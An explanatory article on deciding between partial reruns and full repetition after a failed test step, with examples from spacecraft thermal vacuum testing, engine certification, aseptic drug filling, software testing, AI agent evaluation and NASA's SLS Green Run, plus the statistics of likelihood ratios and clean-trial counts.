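# Partial Reruns or Full Repetition After a Failed Test Step

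## What must be decided after a test step fails

Many tests of complex systems run as a series of steps, each with its own criterion for passing. For example, a spacecraft goes through cycles of heat and cold in a vacuum chamber, a program works through a script of inputs, and an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) may take dozens of actions to finish one task. When a step fails, the evaluator must decide whether to repeat the whole test, repeat only part of it, or carry on and count the failure against the system. Full repeats are slow and can wear out hardware, but partial repeats leave parts of the system untested since it was last changed. Engineers in spaceflight, aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and software have each settled this question differently.

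### The kinds of rerun

Take a test with ten steps. Steps 1 to 6 pass, step 7 fails, and the engineers stop, find what looks like the cause and make a repair. The repair might be a code fix, a new part or, for an AI model, further training. Steps 8 to 10 have not run yet. The engineers could now:

- run all ten steps again from step 1, giving no credit for the earlier passes (full repetition);
- run step 7 alone;
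- pick up the interrupted test at step 7 and go on to step 10 (continuation);
- run step 7 and every step that the repair could have affected (a targeted rerun);
- run a shortened version of all ten steps;
- take out the repaired part and test it by itself.

Anything shorter than full repetition is a partial rerun.

Welch, Wright and Juranek (2017), in *Mission Assurance Implications of Space Vehicle (SV) Thermal Vacuum Retest*, surveyed how six American contractors decide whether to put a repaired spacecraft back into the vacuum chamber. A large vehicle often needs more than 50 days in vacuum to complete four hot and cold cycles, and a retest can add six months or more to the schedule of a big national security program, so it matters what counts as a retest. If engineers halt the test after the first cycle, fix the hardware and then run the remaining cycles, Welch and colleagues class that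 as a continuation. They do the same when a test stops in its last cycle and restarts with a few extra "penalty" cycles. Their count of 41 retests among 350 vehicles therefore excludes every stop, repair and restart within the original test.

A repaired unit usually also gets its own test. The military standard that Welch and colleagues cite requires at least three thermal cycles and one minute of random vibration along each of three axes. Their general rule is to retest at the lowest complete level of assembly that can re-establish fitness for flight, partly because testing the unit alone can stress it more and reveal more than testing the whole vehicle. However, a bench test cannot show that technicians reinstalled the unit properly, with each connector mated and the neighbouring hardware undamaged.

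Software testers have a similar range of options. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the entry-level text of an international body that certifies testers, recommends running every test that failed because of the defect, or adding new tests to cover the fix. When time or money is short, it allows testers to run only the steps that should reproduce the failure, which in this case means step 7 alone.

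### Three questions a rerun can help to answer

Much of the disagreement over how much of a test to repeat comes from treating three questions as one: whether the failure was real, whether the repair worked, and whether the whole system meets the requirement.

Before anyone repairs anything, the team must decide whether the failure was real. Welch and colleagues describe how spacecraft teams stop to determine whether the item under test failed or the fault lay in the test setup, software, procedures, equipment or a human error. A run counts as failed if the item did not meet the requirement in a valid test, but if a chamber lost power or a server crashed, the run is invalid and provides no information about the system. People dispute who may declare a run invalid and on what proof, because doing so discards a bad result.

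The question is harder for systems that behave differently from run to run, as AI agents do. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing companies' AI agents, traces the variation to rounding in computer arithmetic and to the way servers group requests into batches. Both persist at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove randomness. The effect can be large. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a budget model that succeeded on 29.6% of single trials but passed all five trials on only 8.0% of tasks. If the engineers rerun step 7 before changing anything and it passes, they have learned very little, because a fault that appears in 30% of runs would still let the step pass 70% of the time.

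Testers call the check on a repair confirmation testing. *Fundamentals of Testing*, from ASTQB, the American counterpart of ISTQB, gives the usual order of work: reproduce the failure, diagnose it, fix the cause, then confirm the fix. Reproducing the failure is easy to skip when the cause looks obvious, but besides helping with diagnosis, it gives engineers some idea of how often the fault appears. Without that, they cannot tell how strongly a clean rerun suggests that the fix worked.

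A repair can also do harm elsewhere in the system. ISTQB calls the search for such harm regression testing, whether in the changed component, other components or connected systems. It advises doing an impact analysis first to decide how far to search. Welch and colleagues list three doubts about any repaired spacecraft: whether the engineers found the true root cause, whether they corrected it properly, and whether the fix introduced new problems. A clean rerun of step 7 gives evidence about the root cause and the correction, but little about new problems.

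Showing that the system meets the requirement also takes more than showing that the repair broke nothing. In the ten-step example, steps 8 to 10 never ran, so their results are unknown even if the repair was harmless. A system can also pass all ten steps once and still fail too often in service.

### How much a clean rerun is worth

The evidential weight of a result is how strongly it favours one hypothesis over another. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the odds that someone gave a hypothesis beforehand by this ratio gives the odds they should hold afterwards. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good credits Alan Turing with using the idea in wartime codebreaking in 1941. Good reserves "weight" for the logarithm of the ratio, so that the weights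 of independent pieces of evidence can be added. One of his examples is a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six a third of the time. Each six favours "loaded" by 2 to 1, and any other throw favours "fair" by 5 to 4.

The same reasoning applies to step 7. Suppose the unrepaired fault shows up in 30% of runs and step 7 always passes once the fault is gone. A clean rerun then has probability 1 if the repair worked and 0.7 if it did not, so it multiplies the odds that the repair worked by 1/0.7, or about 1.4. An engineer who began at 50% confidence should move to 59%. Ten independent clean reruns multiply the odds by 1/0.7^10, or about 35, which would take the same engineer from 50% to 97%. Under these assumptions, a single failure at step 7 in the ten reruns would show that the repair had not worked.

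Rerunning only step 7 cannot show whether the repair broke an earlier step. Step 7 is equally likely to pass whether the repair was harmless or broke step 3, because the rerun does not include step 3. The likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses therefore stays at 1 to 1, however many times step 7 is rerun.

| Clean reruns of step 7 | "Repaired" over "unrepaired", fault seen in 30% of runs | The same, fault seen in 5% of runs | "Harmless" over "broke step 3" |
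| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 5 | 5.9 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 35 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 20 | about 1,250 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The ratio is exactly 1 to 1 only if the damage at step 3 has no effect on step 7. If both steps use the same power supply, or the same weights in a neural network, a broken step 3 might make trouble at step 7 a little more likely, and clean reruns would then be some evidence that step 3 works. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the steps are connected, which has to be established separately from the rerun.

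Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same result for safety tests of AI models, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model. The strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on how much more often the procedure would succeed against an unsafe model than against a safe one. If those rates are 90% and 10%, a single failed attempt to elicit harm favours "safe" by 9 to 1. If both are 90%, a failed attempt provides no evidence either way, despite the procedure's high success rate. Rescoring or aggregating the results afterwards cannot add evidence that the trials did not provide. In the ten-step test, therefore, the engineers cannot make up for leaving out step 3 by analysing step 7 more cleverly.

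A rerun can also be weak evidence because the fault is rare, as the table's third column shows. Ten clean reruns against a fault that appears one time in twenty yield a ratio of only 1.7 to 1, and it would take about 70 to match the 35 to 1 of the more common fault. Kaur gives an example from AI benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, the result is decent evidence, nearly 14 to 1, that its rate of harm is 0.5% rather than 1%. The same result favors a rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by only about 1.3 to 1.

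A likelihood ratio also compares only the hypotheses chosen for it, so comparing "repaired" with "unrepaired" leaves out the possibility of a partial repair. If the repair cut the fault from 30% of runs to 10%, ten clean reruns would look decisive against "unrepaired" but would favour "fully repaired" over "partly repaired" by less than 3 to 1.

Full repetition does reach step 3, but it tests each step only once. If the repair broke step 3 outright, one run will reveal it. If the repair left step 3 failing in 30% of runs, one clean full repetition favours "harmless" by the same 1.4 to 1 as before.

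### From clean runs to a claim about the system

Requirements often limit the failure rate, which can be checked with a standard calculation. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. With p at 5%, the probability of 59 trials without a failure is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. For 58 trials it is 5.1%, just too high for 95% confidence. An evaluator who sees 59 trials without a failure can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. A system that fails 5% of the time or more would pass this test, and so be falsely accepted, less than one time in twenty.

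A test that permits one failure needs 93 trials rather than 59, because a system with a 5% failure rate has just under a 5% chance of producing no more than one failure in 93. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) lists both numbers for reactor safety work, where the trials are runs of a computer simulation and the aim is an upper bound on 95% of the outcomes. Using the highest result as the bound requires 59 runs, the second highest 93 and the third highest 124. These figures assume that the evaluator fixed the number of trials and the permitted failures beforehand. Extending a test after a failure requires separate stopping rules.

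A few clean trials show much less than people tend to assume. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers a rule that lets an AI agent act without human approval after ten clean approvals, and finds that ten clean trials cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9% at 95% confidence. The same limit applies to the ten clean reruns that favoured "repaired" by 35 to 1. They are good evidence against a 30% fault but poor evidence that the failure rate is low. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* requires every safety case to pass on all of three to five repeats before release. By the same formula, five clean repeats of one case cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 45% on that case, so assurance has to come from testing many different cases rather than from repeating any one. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for regression tests of AI agents, adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for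 results with too little evidence to decide. In its worked example, an agent has to pass 85% of the time, but 50 trials establish only that it passes at least 78.9% of the time.

The formula also applies only to trials like those the evaluator ran, so fifty-nine clean reruns of step 7 support a claim only about step 7. To support a claim about failures in service, evaluators need operational testing, in which they draw cases at random in the proportions that real use would produce. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe such a test for a nuclear reactor's shutdown software. The software had to handle 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure to show, at 99% confidence, that it would fail less than once in a thousand. A simulator makes that many trials feasible, but fifty-nine full thermal vacuum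 tests of one spacecraft, at 50 days each, would take eight years. The conditions of the trials matter too. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that if a human reviewer was catching the agent's mistakes during the ten clean approvals, the record is evidence about the reviewer rather than the agent.

The count of 93 trials with one failure is also valid only if the system stayed the same throughout, which is no longer true after a repair partway through. Strictly, the trials before the repair tested a different system, though the difference may be only a single line of code or a single connector. The three positions on what to do differ in how much weight they give those earlier trials.

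One position is to treat the repaired system as new and repeat the whole test, ignoring any passes from before the repair. Another is to repeat only the steps affected by the failure or the repair, and let earlier passes stand unless an analysis connects them to the change. Littlewood and Wright defend a third position, which is to count every attempt and lengthen the test. The failure stays on the record after the repair, and the system must complete enough further trials without failure to outweigh it.

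## The case for repeating the whole test

An American military specification, *MIL-D-70789A (AR)*, states that any rework or modification of the equipment "voids all prior inspections". The reasoning is that a test result describes the equipment as it was on the day of the test. If engineers then change a part or a line of code, they have a different system, which has not passed any of the steps. The engineers in the ten-step example should therefore start again at step 1.

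The same sentence of the specification softens the rule by letting a government representative decide whether the contractor must also redo the earlier tests. The contractor must still repeat the failed test on newly selected samples. An older specification, *MIL-T-26219A*, requires the contractor to repeat "all necessary tests" after a correction but does not define "necessary".

The argument for repeating the whole test is easier to defend as a rule about the burden of proof, under which earlier passes don't count until someone shows that the change could not have affected them. If every change voided every pass, no equipment could enter service with a valid result, because testing itself changes hardware and most equipment gets some maintenance between its last test and its first use. Supporters of the burden-of-proof version have four reasons for thinking that this is hard to show, or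 that the people who want to show it are the wrong people to ask.

### New faults and faults between steps

A repair can break something that worked. A technician who opens a panel to replace a pump might pinch a cable that step 3 depends on, and engineers focused on the pump may not think to check the cable. Full repetition does not require anyone to guess where the damage is. A targeted rerun requires engineers to work out which steps the repair could have affected, just after the system failed in a way they did not expect.

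Even so, one clean run through the steps is weak evidence against an intermittent fault. If there is a 10% chance that the repair left step 3 failing in 30% of runs, it takes seven clean repeats to bring that chance below 1%.

Steps can also interact, so that a system passes each one separately but fails when it runs them in sequence. Makers of sterile injectable drugs, for example, sterilize the drug, vials and stoppers separately, then assemble them in a clean room. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Sterile Drug Products Produced by Aseptic Processing* (2004) notes that contamination during assembly undoes the earlier sterilization. The agency therefore expects manufacturers to test the whole operation with a "media fill". They run the line with a nutrient broth in place of the drug, seal the containers, incubate them for at least 14 days and look for microbial growth.

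Many of the risks FDA wants a media fill to include, such as operator fatigue, shift changes, gown changes and stoppages, occur only in a long run with people in it. If contamination happens when a tired operator clears a jam in the last hour, a short trial of the filling step will miss it. For lines that rely on manual filling, the simulation should generally last at least as long as real production. FDA accepts shorter runs on automated lines, usually starting at 5,000 to 10,000 units, if they still include the interventions that matter. Even a "whole" test of this kind is a sample of the real operation, and its designer has to choose what to include by judging which parts could interact.

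### Wear, heat and interrupted runs

Some tests measure what builds up over time. To certify a jet engine, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 14* requires at least 150 hours of running, made up of the same six-hour sequence 25 times. For most engines, each sequence contains:

- an hour that alternates five minutes at takeoff power with five at idle;
- two hours of sustained high power;
- two and a half hours of stepping through the cruise speeds;
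- half an hour of rapid accelerations.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Engine Overtorque Test, Calibration Test, Endurance Test, and Teardown Inspection*, describes the endurance test as an accelerated severity test, not a simulation of service. After the test, engineers take the engine apart and inspect it. The result depends on the condition of the parts at that point, and a part fitted at hour 120 of the 150-hour test would have run for only 30 hours.

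The rules do not require an engine to restart the test from hour zero after a failure. Under *14 C.F.R. § 33.99*, the manufacturer may service the engine and make minor repairs during the test. If the servicing or the stops become excessive, or the engine needs a major repair or a replacement part, it must undergo "any additional tests the Administrator finds necessary". The regulation sets no number of extra hours. FAA guidance calls these additional tests penalty runs. Under that guidance, when a part fails, the manufacturer should find the cause, assess the effect on durability and justify the correction "before resuming the test", which suggests that the test continues rather than restarts.

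The European rule is more specific about interruptions. *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for Engines (CS-E) Amendment 8* (2025), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), divides the test into non-stop stages. If the engine stops during a stage, the manufacturer must repeat that stage "unless it is considered to be unnecessary". The manufacturer may have to repeat the complete test if there are too many stops, but the document sets no limit. American law has a similar provision for a two-hour supplementary test of some helicopter engines. The manufacturer must repeat an interrupted sequence unless it can show that continuing would not make the test less severe.

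These rules make sense because an engine loses its heat when it stops but keeps its metal fatigue, worn surfaces and creep (the slow stretching of hot metal under load). The FAA guidance requires speeds and gas temperature to settle at their limits before each five-minute takeoff period begins. Repeating the interrupted stage brings back the heat, and the fatigue from earlier stages is still in the metal. A complete restart on the same engine would add to that fatigue. An engine that stopped at hour 120 and went back to the beginning would finish with 270 hours on every original part. If one of those parts broke at hour 250, the failure would be weak evidence about whether the engine could meet a 150-hour requirement.

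Stopping can also stress the engine. The American test includes 100 engine starts, 25 of them after a shutdown of at least two hours. When EASA consulted on a similar test for electric and hybrid engines, the British regulator objected that an endurance test is primarily a "non-stop test" and asked how that could work if batteries needed recharging. EASA answered in *MOC-EHPS.420 Endurance Demonstration* that the aim was to complete a series of cycles, with pauses allowed between them.

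MIL-STD-810, the American military's standard for environmental testing, comes closer to full repetition. In its high-temperature method, if the test item fails, the team restarts the entire test, preferably with a new item but otherwise with the old one repaired. A new item solves the problem of the 270-hour engine because it has no wear from the abandoned run. If the chamber breaks down during a cycling test and the temperature drifts back towards room conditions, the team returns only to the end of the last completed cycle.

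The argument from cumulative stress supports repeating every step since the stress was last at the right level. Sometimes that is the whole test, but often it is only one stage.

### Taking the choice away

The people who decide how much of a test to repeat often pay for the repeat, and they decide after seeing which step failed. A rule written beforehand removes the temptation to pick the cheapest option that looks acceptable. The European Union adopted such a rule for sterile filling in 2022, when it revised Annex 1 to its manufacturing standards. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, any contaminated unit now fails a simulated filling run, and the manufacturer must investigate, correct the problem and then complete three consecutive successful runs. Under FDA guidance, the response depends more on the circumstances.

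| Result of the media fill | FDA guidance (2004) | EU Annex 1 (2022) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 contaminated unit, fewer than 5,000 filled | Investigate, then revalidate the line | Failed run: investigate, correct, then three consecutive clean runs |
| 1 contaminated unit, 5,000 to 10,000 filled | Investigate and consider a repeat | The same |
| 1 contaminated unit, more than 10,000 filled | Investigate | The same |
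| 2 contaminated units, 5,000 or more filled | Investigate, then revalidate the line | The same |

FDA also recommends three consecutive runs for a new line, so in effect the European rule treats a failed line as a new one. Suppose a line contaminates one unit in 10,000, independently of the others. A run of 10,000 units will then come out clean 37% of the time, but three in a row will do so only 5% of the time. In practice, contamination is unlikely to be independent from vial to vial, and FDA warns against expecting the number of contaminated units to rise in proportion to the size of the run. If microbes get in through a clumsy intervention or a torn glove, the number of separate runs matters more than the number of vials, which is a reason to require three runs instead of one very long one.

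Requiring a fixed number of reruns ignores what the investigation found. Under FDA's guidance, a manufacturer that has corrected the problem performs a "run(s)" to confirm the correction, while one that cannot explain the failure may need three consecutive successes. That distinction seems right, because a known cause and remedy give some reason to trust the repair before any rerun, whereas without a known cause the clean runs are the only evidence. PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, takes a similar view of process validation more generally. Its updated guideline bases the number of validation batches on sound science, understanding of the process and risk, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists.

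Repeating a test does not diagnose the failure either. RAPS also reports that an FDA official described a company whose media fills failed repeatedly and which never found the root cause. Littlewood and Wright prove that a team that simply restarts the same test after every failure may not be acting cautiously.

A strict rule that requires three more runs after one bad vial can also give the manufacturer a strong incentive to argue that the failed run should not count. GMP Publishing advises manufacturers to consider this argument, on the grounds that the simulation's own departures from normal production can introduce contamination, and notes that Annex 1 does not specify when a run may be invalidated. The engine rules and *MIL-D-70789A* instead address the conflict of interest by allowing a choice of rerun but giving the final decision to an official who does not have to pay for it. This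 keeps most of the benefit of a fixed rule, as long as the official understands the system well enough to disagree with its maker.

### The SLS Green Run

NASA faced the decision in January 2021 with the core stage of the Space Launch System (SLS), its new Moon rocket. The core stage holds the main propellant tanks and four RS-25 engines. NASA was testing the stage for the rocket's first mission, the uncrewed Artemis I, in a series of eight tests called the Green Run. The last was a "hot fire" at Stennis Space Center in Mississippi, in which all four engines would burn together for the first time. Aviation Week gives the planned duration as 485 seconds, but on January 16 the engines shut down after 67.2 seconds.

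The flight computer had just begun to swivel the engines hard, as it would to steer the rocket in flight, and this deliberately worked the hydraulic system at its maximum required rate. NASASpaceflight (2021) reported that the hydraulic readings dipped just below a limit in the test software. The hardware had not broken. Boeing, the stage's main contractor, describes the limits behind the shutdown as intentionally conservative and applicable only to the ground test in its *SLS Green Run test update* (2021). A faulty electrical harness had also triggered a "Major Component Failure" warning on one engine, but it did not contribute to the shutdown.

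The short firing still produced much useful data. NASA's *Green Run Update* (2021) reports that the team completed the automated launch sequence and final countdown, pressurized the tanks, fed the engines, ran them at 109% power, and operated the steering system. NASASpaceflight quotes Julie Bassler, the NASA manager responsible for the stage, as saying that the firing produced all the data needed for three of ten verification objectives, part of the data for six, and none for one. Sloss (2021) reports in *NASA decides to redo SLS Green Run Static Fire* that the team also missed three special steering experiments.

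Before the test, Boeing's program manager had said engineers needed about 250 seconds of firing to have high confidence in the vehicle. They got roughly a quarter of that. SpacePolicyOnline's *SLS Hot Fire Shutdown Due To Conservative Testing Parameters, Not Engine Malfunction* (2021) reported that NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, still thought it might be possible to skip a second firing and do whatever else was needed once the stage reached Florida.

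NASA decided to fire the engines again. It estimated that a run of at least about four minutes would provide significant data, but planned for the full eight so that the test would cover more of what happens during launch and ascent. The team had no practical way to run only the missing seven minutes, because the engines, tanks and hydraulics had to run for the first 67 seconds to reach the condition they would be in at second 68.

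Before the second attempt, the team adjusted the limits that had stopped the first one, repaired the harness, patched the thermal protection, and dried and refurbished the engines. On March 18 the engines ran for eight minutes and 19 seconds. Engineering News reported that this was as long as the stage would run on a real launch, and that the engines reached 109% thrust and throttled up and down. The stage had previously completed only part of this run, and the firing showed that it could complete all of it without stopping.

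This case supports some of the four arguments much better than others. NASA fired the stage again because it was missing data, not because it believed the repairs had made the stage a new system. It repeated the eighth test and let the other seven stand, although it had changed control settings and repaired wiring since then. It also expected to spend about a month refurbishing the stage after the second firing and then ship it, without a third firing to check that work. The second firing was a full repetition of the hot fire but only a partial rerun of the Green Run.

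The case is much better evidence for the argument from interaction, because the shutdown came when hard steering, running engines and a conservative software limit occurred together for the first time. One clean firing is weak statistical evidence, since the formula for trials without failure rules out only failure rates above 95%. The firing was valuable because engineers could compare its measurements with their predictions for every part of the flight.

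### Cost, delay and wear

The second firing took place two months after the first. The stage was originally due in Florida in February, but the repeat and the refurbishment delayed it well into the spring. The delay can be longer for a satellite. Welch and colleagues estimate that a thermal vacuum retest takes six months or more for a large program. Hogan Lovells notes that many drug manufacturers restart commercial production "at risk" while the vials incubate, and reject those batches if the simulation fails. If a manufacturer waits for each result before starting the next run, three repeats take at least six weeks.

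Faults often cost more when they are found later, which is the usual argument for repeating a whole test. But the saving depends on how likely the repeat is to find something, so this doesn't justify every repeat. NASA had a better reason, because all SLS rockets use the same core stage design. Data from a longer firing would reduce the risk for later missions too, and the agency could spread the cost of two months over the whole program. A repeat that only checked the workmanship on one vehicle would not help later missions in this way.

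Wear is the harder objection, because repeating a test out of caution also wears the hardware. Each time a team fills the core stage with supercold propellant, it uses one of a limited number of loading cycles. After the first firing, 20 remained. NASA was keeping 13 for launch attempts and a rehearsal on the pad for Artemis I, which left seven for everything else. NASA judged that one more firing posed minimal risk to the stage, but it could not have said the same of starting again after every interruption, with no limit on the number of repeats.

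When the test item is one of many, the evaluator can avoid most of this by testing a fresh one, the preferred option in MIL-STD-810. A manufacturer can wear out an engine that will never carry passengers, and a drug company can throw away 10,000 vials of broth. When there is only one spacecraft or rocket stage, every repeat uses up some of the hardware's life before it has to fly.

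## The case for repeating only what the failure and repair touched

Nearly every large satellite needs some repair after its first thermal vacuum test, so a strict rule of full repetition would send nearly all of them back into the chamber. American contractors usually repair the faulty unit, test it on a bench, put it back and move on. Engineers who defend this practice accept that repeating everything would give the most confidence. Welch (2010) says so in *Flight Unit Qualification Guidelines*, but adds that programs don't always repeat everything and should assess the risk when they compromise. The engineers argue that a rerun should address the doubt that remains after the repair, at the lowest level of assembly where a test can settle it.

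The most detailed account of how this works is a survey by Welch and colleagues for the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises American military space programs.

### Why a bench test can be more severe

Satellite engineers first put each unit, such as a radio or a power controller, through hot and cold cycles by itself. Later they put the whole satellite through them in a vacuum. The unit test is meant to make weak parts fail, while the full satellite test mainly shows that the satellite works at the temperatures expected in flight.

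Welch (2026), in *Introduction & Application of SSC-S-016*, gives typical figures for the two tests. An electronic unit goes through 14 cycles, each with a temperature swing of at least 85°C. Inside a vehicle, where heaters and heat pipes even out the temperature, the same unit may see a swing of only 30°C, and the vehicle test has four cycles. The military test standard compares such tests by assuming that the fatigue from one cycle grows with the temperature swing to the power of 1.4:

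equivalent cycles = cycles run × (swing ÷ 85°C)^1.4

The vehicle test's four cycles at 30°C are equivalent to about 0.9 of one unit-level cycle. The minimum unit retest has three thermal cycles, usually over the original temperature range, so it stresses the repair about three times as much as repeating the whole vehicle test would. An engineer worried about a solder joint inside the box should therefore prefer the unit retest. Finding a fault at unit level also saves money and time, since Welch puts the cost and delay of fixing one at vehicle level at ten times those at unit level.

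Three cycles is a low minimum. The parts that did not fail have already been through the full set, and more cycles would wear them for little benefit. Weak parts tend to fail early, so the cycles are not really independent trials. If they were, three clean ones could not rule out a failure rate of up to 63% per cycle. Welch reports that, in two data sets covering about 2,500 units, half of the failures came in the first cycle but it took about 14 cycles to find 95% of them, so a three-cycle retest could easily miss something. Welch and colleagues suggest that a program may need to repeat the unit's full acceptance test after a large repair.

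In the original unit test, the last three thermal cycles must also be free of failures, so a unit that fails on the ninth of ten cycles can't pass by finishing the tenth. Contractors sometimes ask for relief from this rule, but Welch advises against granting it because a unit could then "limp through" with hidden defects.

### What customers and contractors fear

Welch and colleagues describe a customer and a contractor with different worries about the same repair. The customer sees many chances for a mistake, because technicians may have to work in a confined space and remove other units to reach the faulty one, and inspectors may not be able to see the result. Analysis cannot remove all of these worries, so the customer may feel that another vehicle test is necessary.

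The contractor may have removed similar units many times and trust the procedure. It may also believe that handling the hardware is the biggest danger and that more testing uses up the satellite's life. These beliefs can lead it to prefer leaving a flawed unit in place and working around the problem. A contractor may object to a retest even when the customer orders it and pays for it, so saving money isn't the whole explanation.

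A thermal retest uses up some of a satellite's fatigue life. In geosynchronous orbit, electronics mounted inside a satellite go through a daily swing of about 5°C, against 50°C or more in the chamber. Under the standard's formula, four cycles of 50°C cause about as much fatigue as 100 days in orbit. That seems modest for satellites that typically have to last more than eight years, but the estimate depends heavily on the formula's exponent. With an exponent of 2 instead of 1.4, the same retest would equal 400 days in orbit. Vibration uses up fatigue life too, and the formula leaves out any damage from handling. The contractor's argument is probably strongest when a satellite has already been through several retests.

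The decision starts with a failure review board, which examines each anomaly, its likely cause, the planned repair and how to check that repair. Technicians then repair and retest the unit while the customer and contractor discuss whether the vehicle needs another thermal vacuum test. They consider the technical risks first, then cost, schedule and chamber availability. Any new anomalies found in a retest go back to the board.

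Customers seldom force a retest on an unwilling contractor. Of the 37 retests for which Welch and colleagues know who decided, the two sides agreed on 57%, the contractor alone chose 35% and the customer alone chose 8%. These figures cover only retests that took place, so they can't show how often a customer wanted a retest but gave in.

### Sixteen considerations

To make these discussions less subjective, Welch and colleagues list 16 considerations in five groups. Many build on retest criteria that an engineer named Hamberg published in 1984.

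| Group | Number of considerations | An example of what raises the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units removed and replaced | 5 | A unit that produces a lot of heat needs good contact with its mounting panel. If the filler between them has gaps, the unit may overheat in a vacuum. |
| Harnesses and connectors | 5 | Technicians have to join some connectors without being able to see them, so it is harder to confirm that they did it properly. |
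| Handling and access | 2 | A heavy unit in a tight space may damage its neighbours on the way in or out, which a bench test of the unit cannot reveal. |
| Design and test history | 2 | The mission depends on the repaired unit, and the satellite carries no backup. |
| Performance verification | 2 | Engineers can check some of the unit's thermal features only after it is back in the vehicle. |

Welch and colleagues recommend rating each consideration on the list as low, medium or high risk, but they set no threshold for a retest, such as a number of removed units or disconnected cables. Two teams could therefore fill in the same list and reach different decisions. Even so, filling it in requires each team to state what it is worried about, which makes it easier to find a test that addresses the worry.

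Suppose that after a repair, engineers estimate a 6% chance that the unit is still faulty, a 3% chance that a technician reinstalled it badly and a 1% chance of damage nearby. A bench test that catches 90% of unit faults cuts the 6% to about 0.6% but doesn't affect the other 4%. If electrical checks at room temperature catch three-quarters of those other problems, about 1% is left. A six-month vacuum retest would then have less than a 2% chance of finding a fault. But if a bad connection would fail only when hot and in a vacuum, the room-temperature checks would miss it and the 4% would remain.

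There are several options between a bench test and a full vehicle retest:

- X-ray the connectors, or use ultrasound to look for gaps under a unit;
- test the subsystem or panel that contains the unit in a smaller vacuum chamber;
- add checks to the vehicle's final test at room temperature;
- heat and cool the whole vehicle in air, if the remaining doubt has nothing to do with vacuum.

Even the last of these can go wrong, because temperatures change faster in air and may overshoot their limits, and moisture can condense on the hardware. The contractor also needs new procedures for it, but already has procedures for the vacuum test.

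A targeted rerun can also grow into something close to full repetition. Welch's unit guidelines treat a part that unplugs as low risk, because a functional test can confirm the replacement. Soldering or welding can damage nearby parts. If technicians must take much of the unit apart, most of its earlier tests probably no longer count, even when the repair is simple. The earlier tests also lose their value if the replacement part has not been through equally severe screening. Software testers face a similar problem when choosing which regression tests to run after a change.

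### The record of 350 satellites

All the satellites in the survey had their first thermal vacuum test between 2000 and 2016. The share that contractors later retested varied by customer.

| Customer | Satellites | Share retested | Approximate number retested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial | 226 | 11% | 25 |
| US defence | about 80 | 18% | 14 |
| US civil government | about 45 | 5% | 2 |
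| All | 350 | 12% | 41 |

The team had expected commercial satellites to have the lowest rate, since they reuse proven designs and usually have fixed-price contracts. Civil government satellites had a lower rate, but that group had only about two retests, so the difference means little. The rate among defence programs also varies with the sample. An earlier study of 29 national security satellites found that as many as 38% had a retest.

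Poor workmanship was the main reason for 26 of the 34 retests with a reported reason. About two-thirds of the retests for which contractors described the failure involved a problem at the interfaces between systems. These interface problems fit the rule about the lowest level of assembly, because a bench test of one unit can't show how it works with the others.

The retests found far fewer failures than the original tests. Satellites in protoqualification, which proves a design on hardware that will itself fly, had averaged 4.6 failures per vehicle. Those in acceptance testing, which mainly checks the workmanship of each vehicle, had averaged 2.0. In the retests, the average was below one.

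It is tempting to conclude that the retests were unnecessary. Welch and colleagues disagree, on the grounds that a retest is supposed to find nothing, and a clean result shows that the repair and reinstallation worked. But the low numbers are weak evidence for that too. Welch (2015), in *Early Environmental Screening of Spacecraft Electronic Units using Pre-Unit-Level Thermal Testing*, lists four possible reasons why a test finds no failures:

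- it did not stress the hardware enough;
- its measurements missed the failures that occurred;
- the hardware was not sensitive to that kind of test;
- the hardware was good.

The first test had also found most of the defects that this kind of test can find, so a retest would produce fewer failures regardless of how well the technicians had done the repair.

The bigger gap is that Welch and colleagues did not track how the 309 satellites that were never retested performed in orbit, so the study can't show whether they failed more often than the others. The team had little time and limited access to flight data, and contractors kept their failure records in different formats. Even with flight data, a simple comparison could mislead. If contractors retest the satellites with the riskiest repairs, those satellites might do worse in orbit even though the retests helped.

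The survey's counting rule also makes partial reruns look rarer than they were. Contractors made some repairs partway through the first test and checked them in the remaining cycles. The survey leaves these out because the contractors already had to run those cycles for the customer. Some of the 309 satellites may therefore have had their repairs checked in a vacuum. The study is good evidence of what experienced contractors do, but it doesn't establish that their choices were safe.

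Later data offer some support to the customer's side. Welch's 2026 course reports 130 serious failures in vehicle thermal vacuum tests of 40 defence satellites between 2001 and 2017, or 3.3 per satellite. Of these, 42% were "escapes", which an earlier test in the same kind of environment should have caught. A bench test that missed a fault the first time may miss it again after the repair. Later satellites of the same design did not have noticeably fewer failures, so a contractor can't count on experience to solve the problem. The data do not include the results of any retests.

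### When earlier tests earn credit

The minimum retest comes from SMC-S-016, a standard that the US Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center revised in 2014. When the center became Space Systems Command, the standard was renamed SSC-S-016 but its content stayed the same. Welch said in June 2026 that the Aerospace Corporation had published a revision with generally less stressful requirements, which was likely to be adopted soon.

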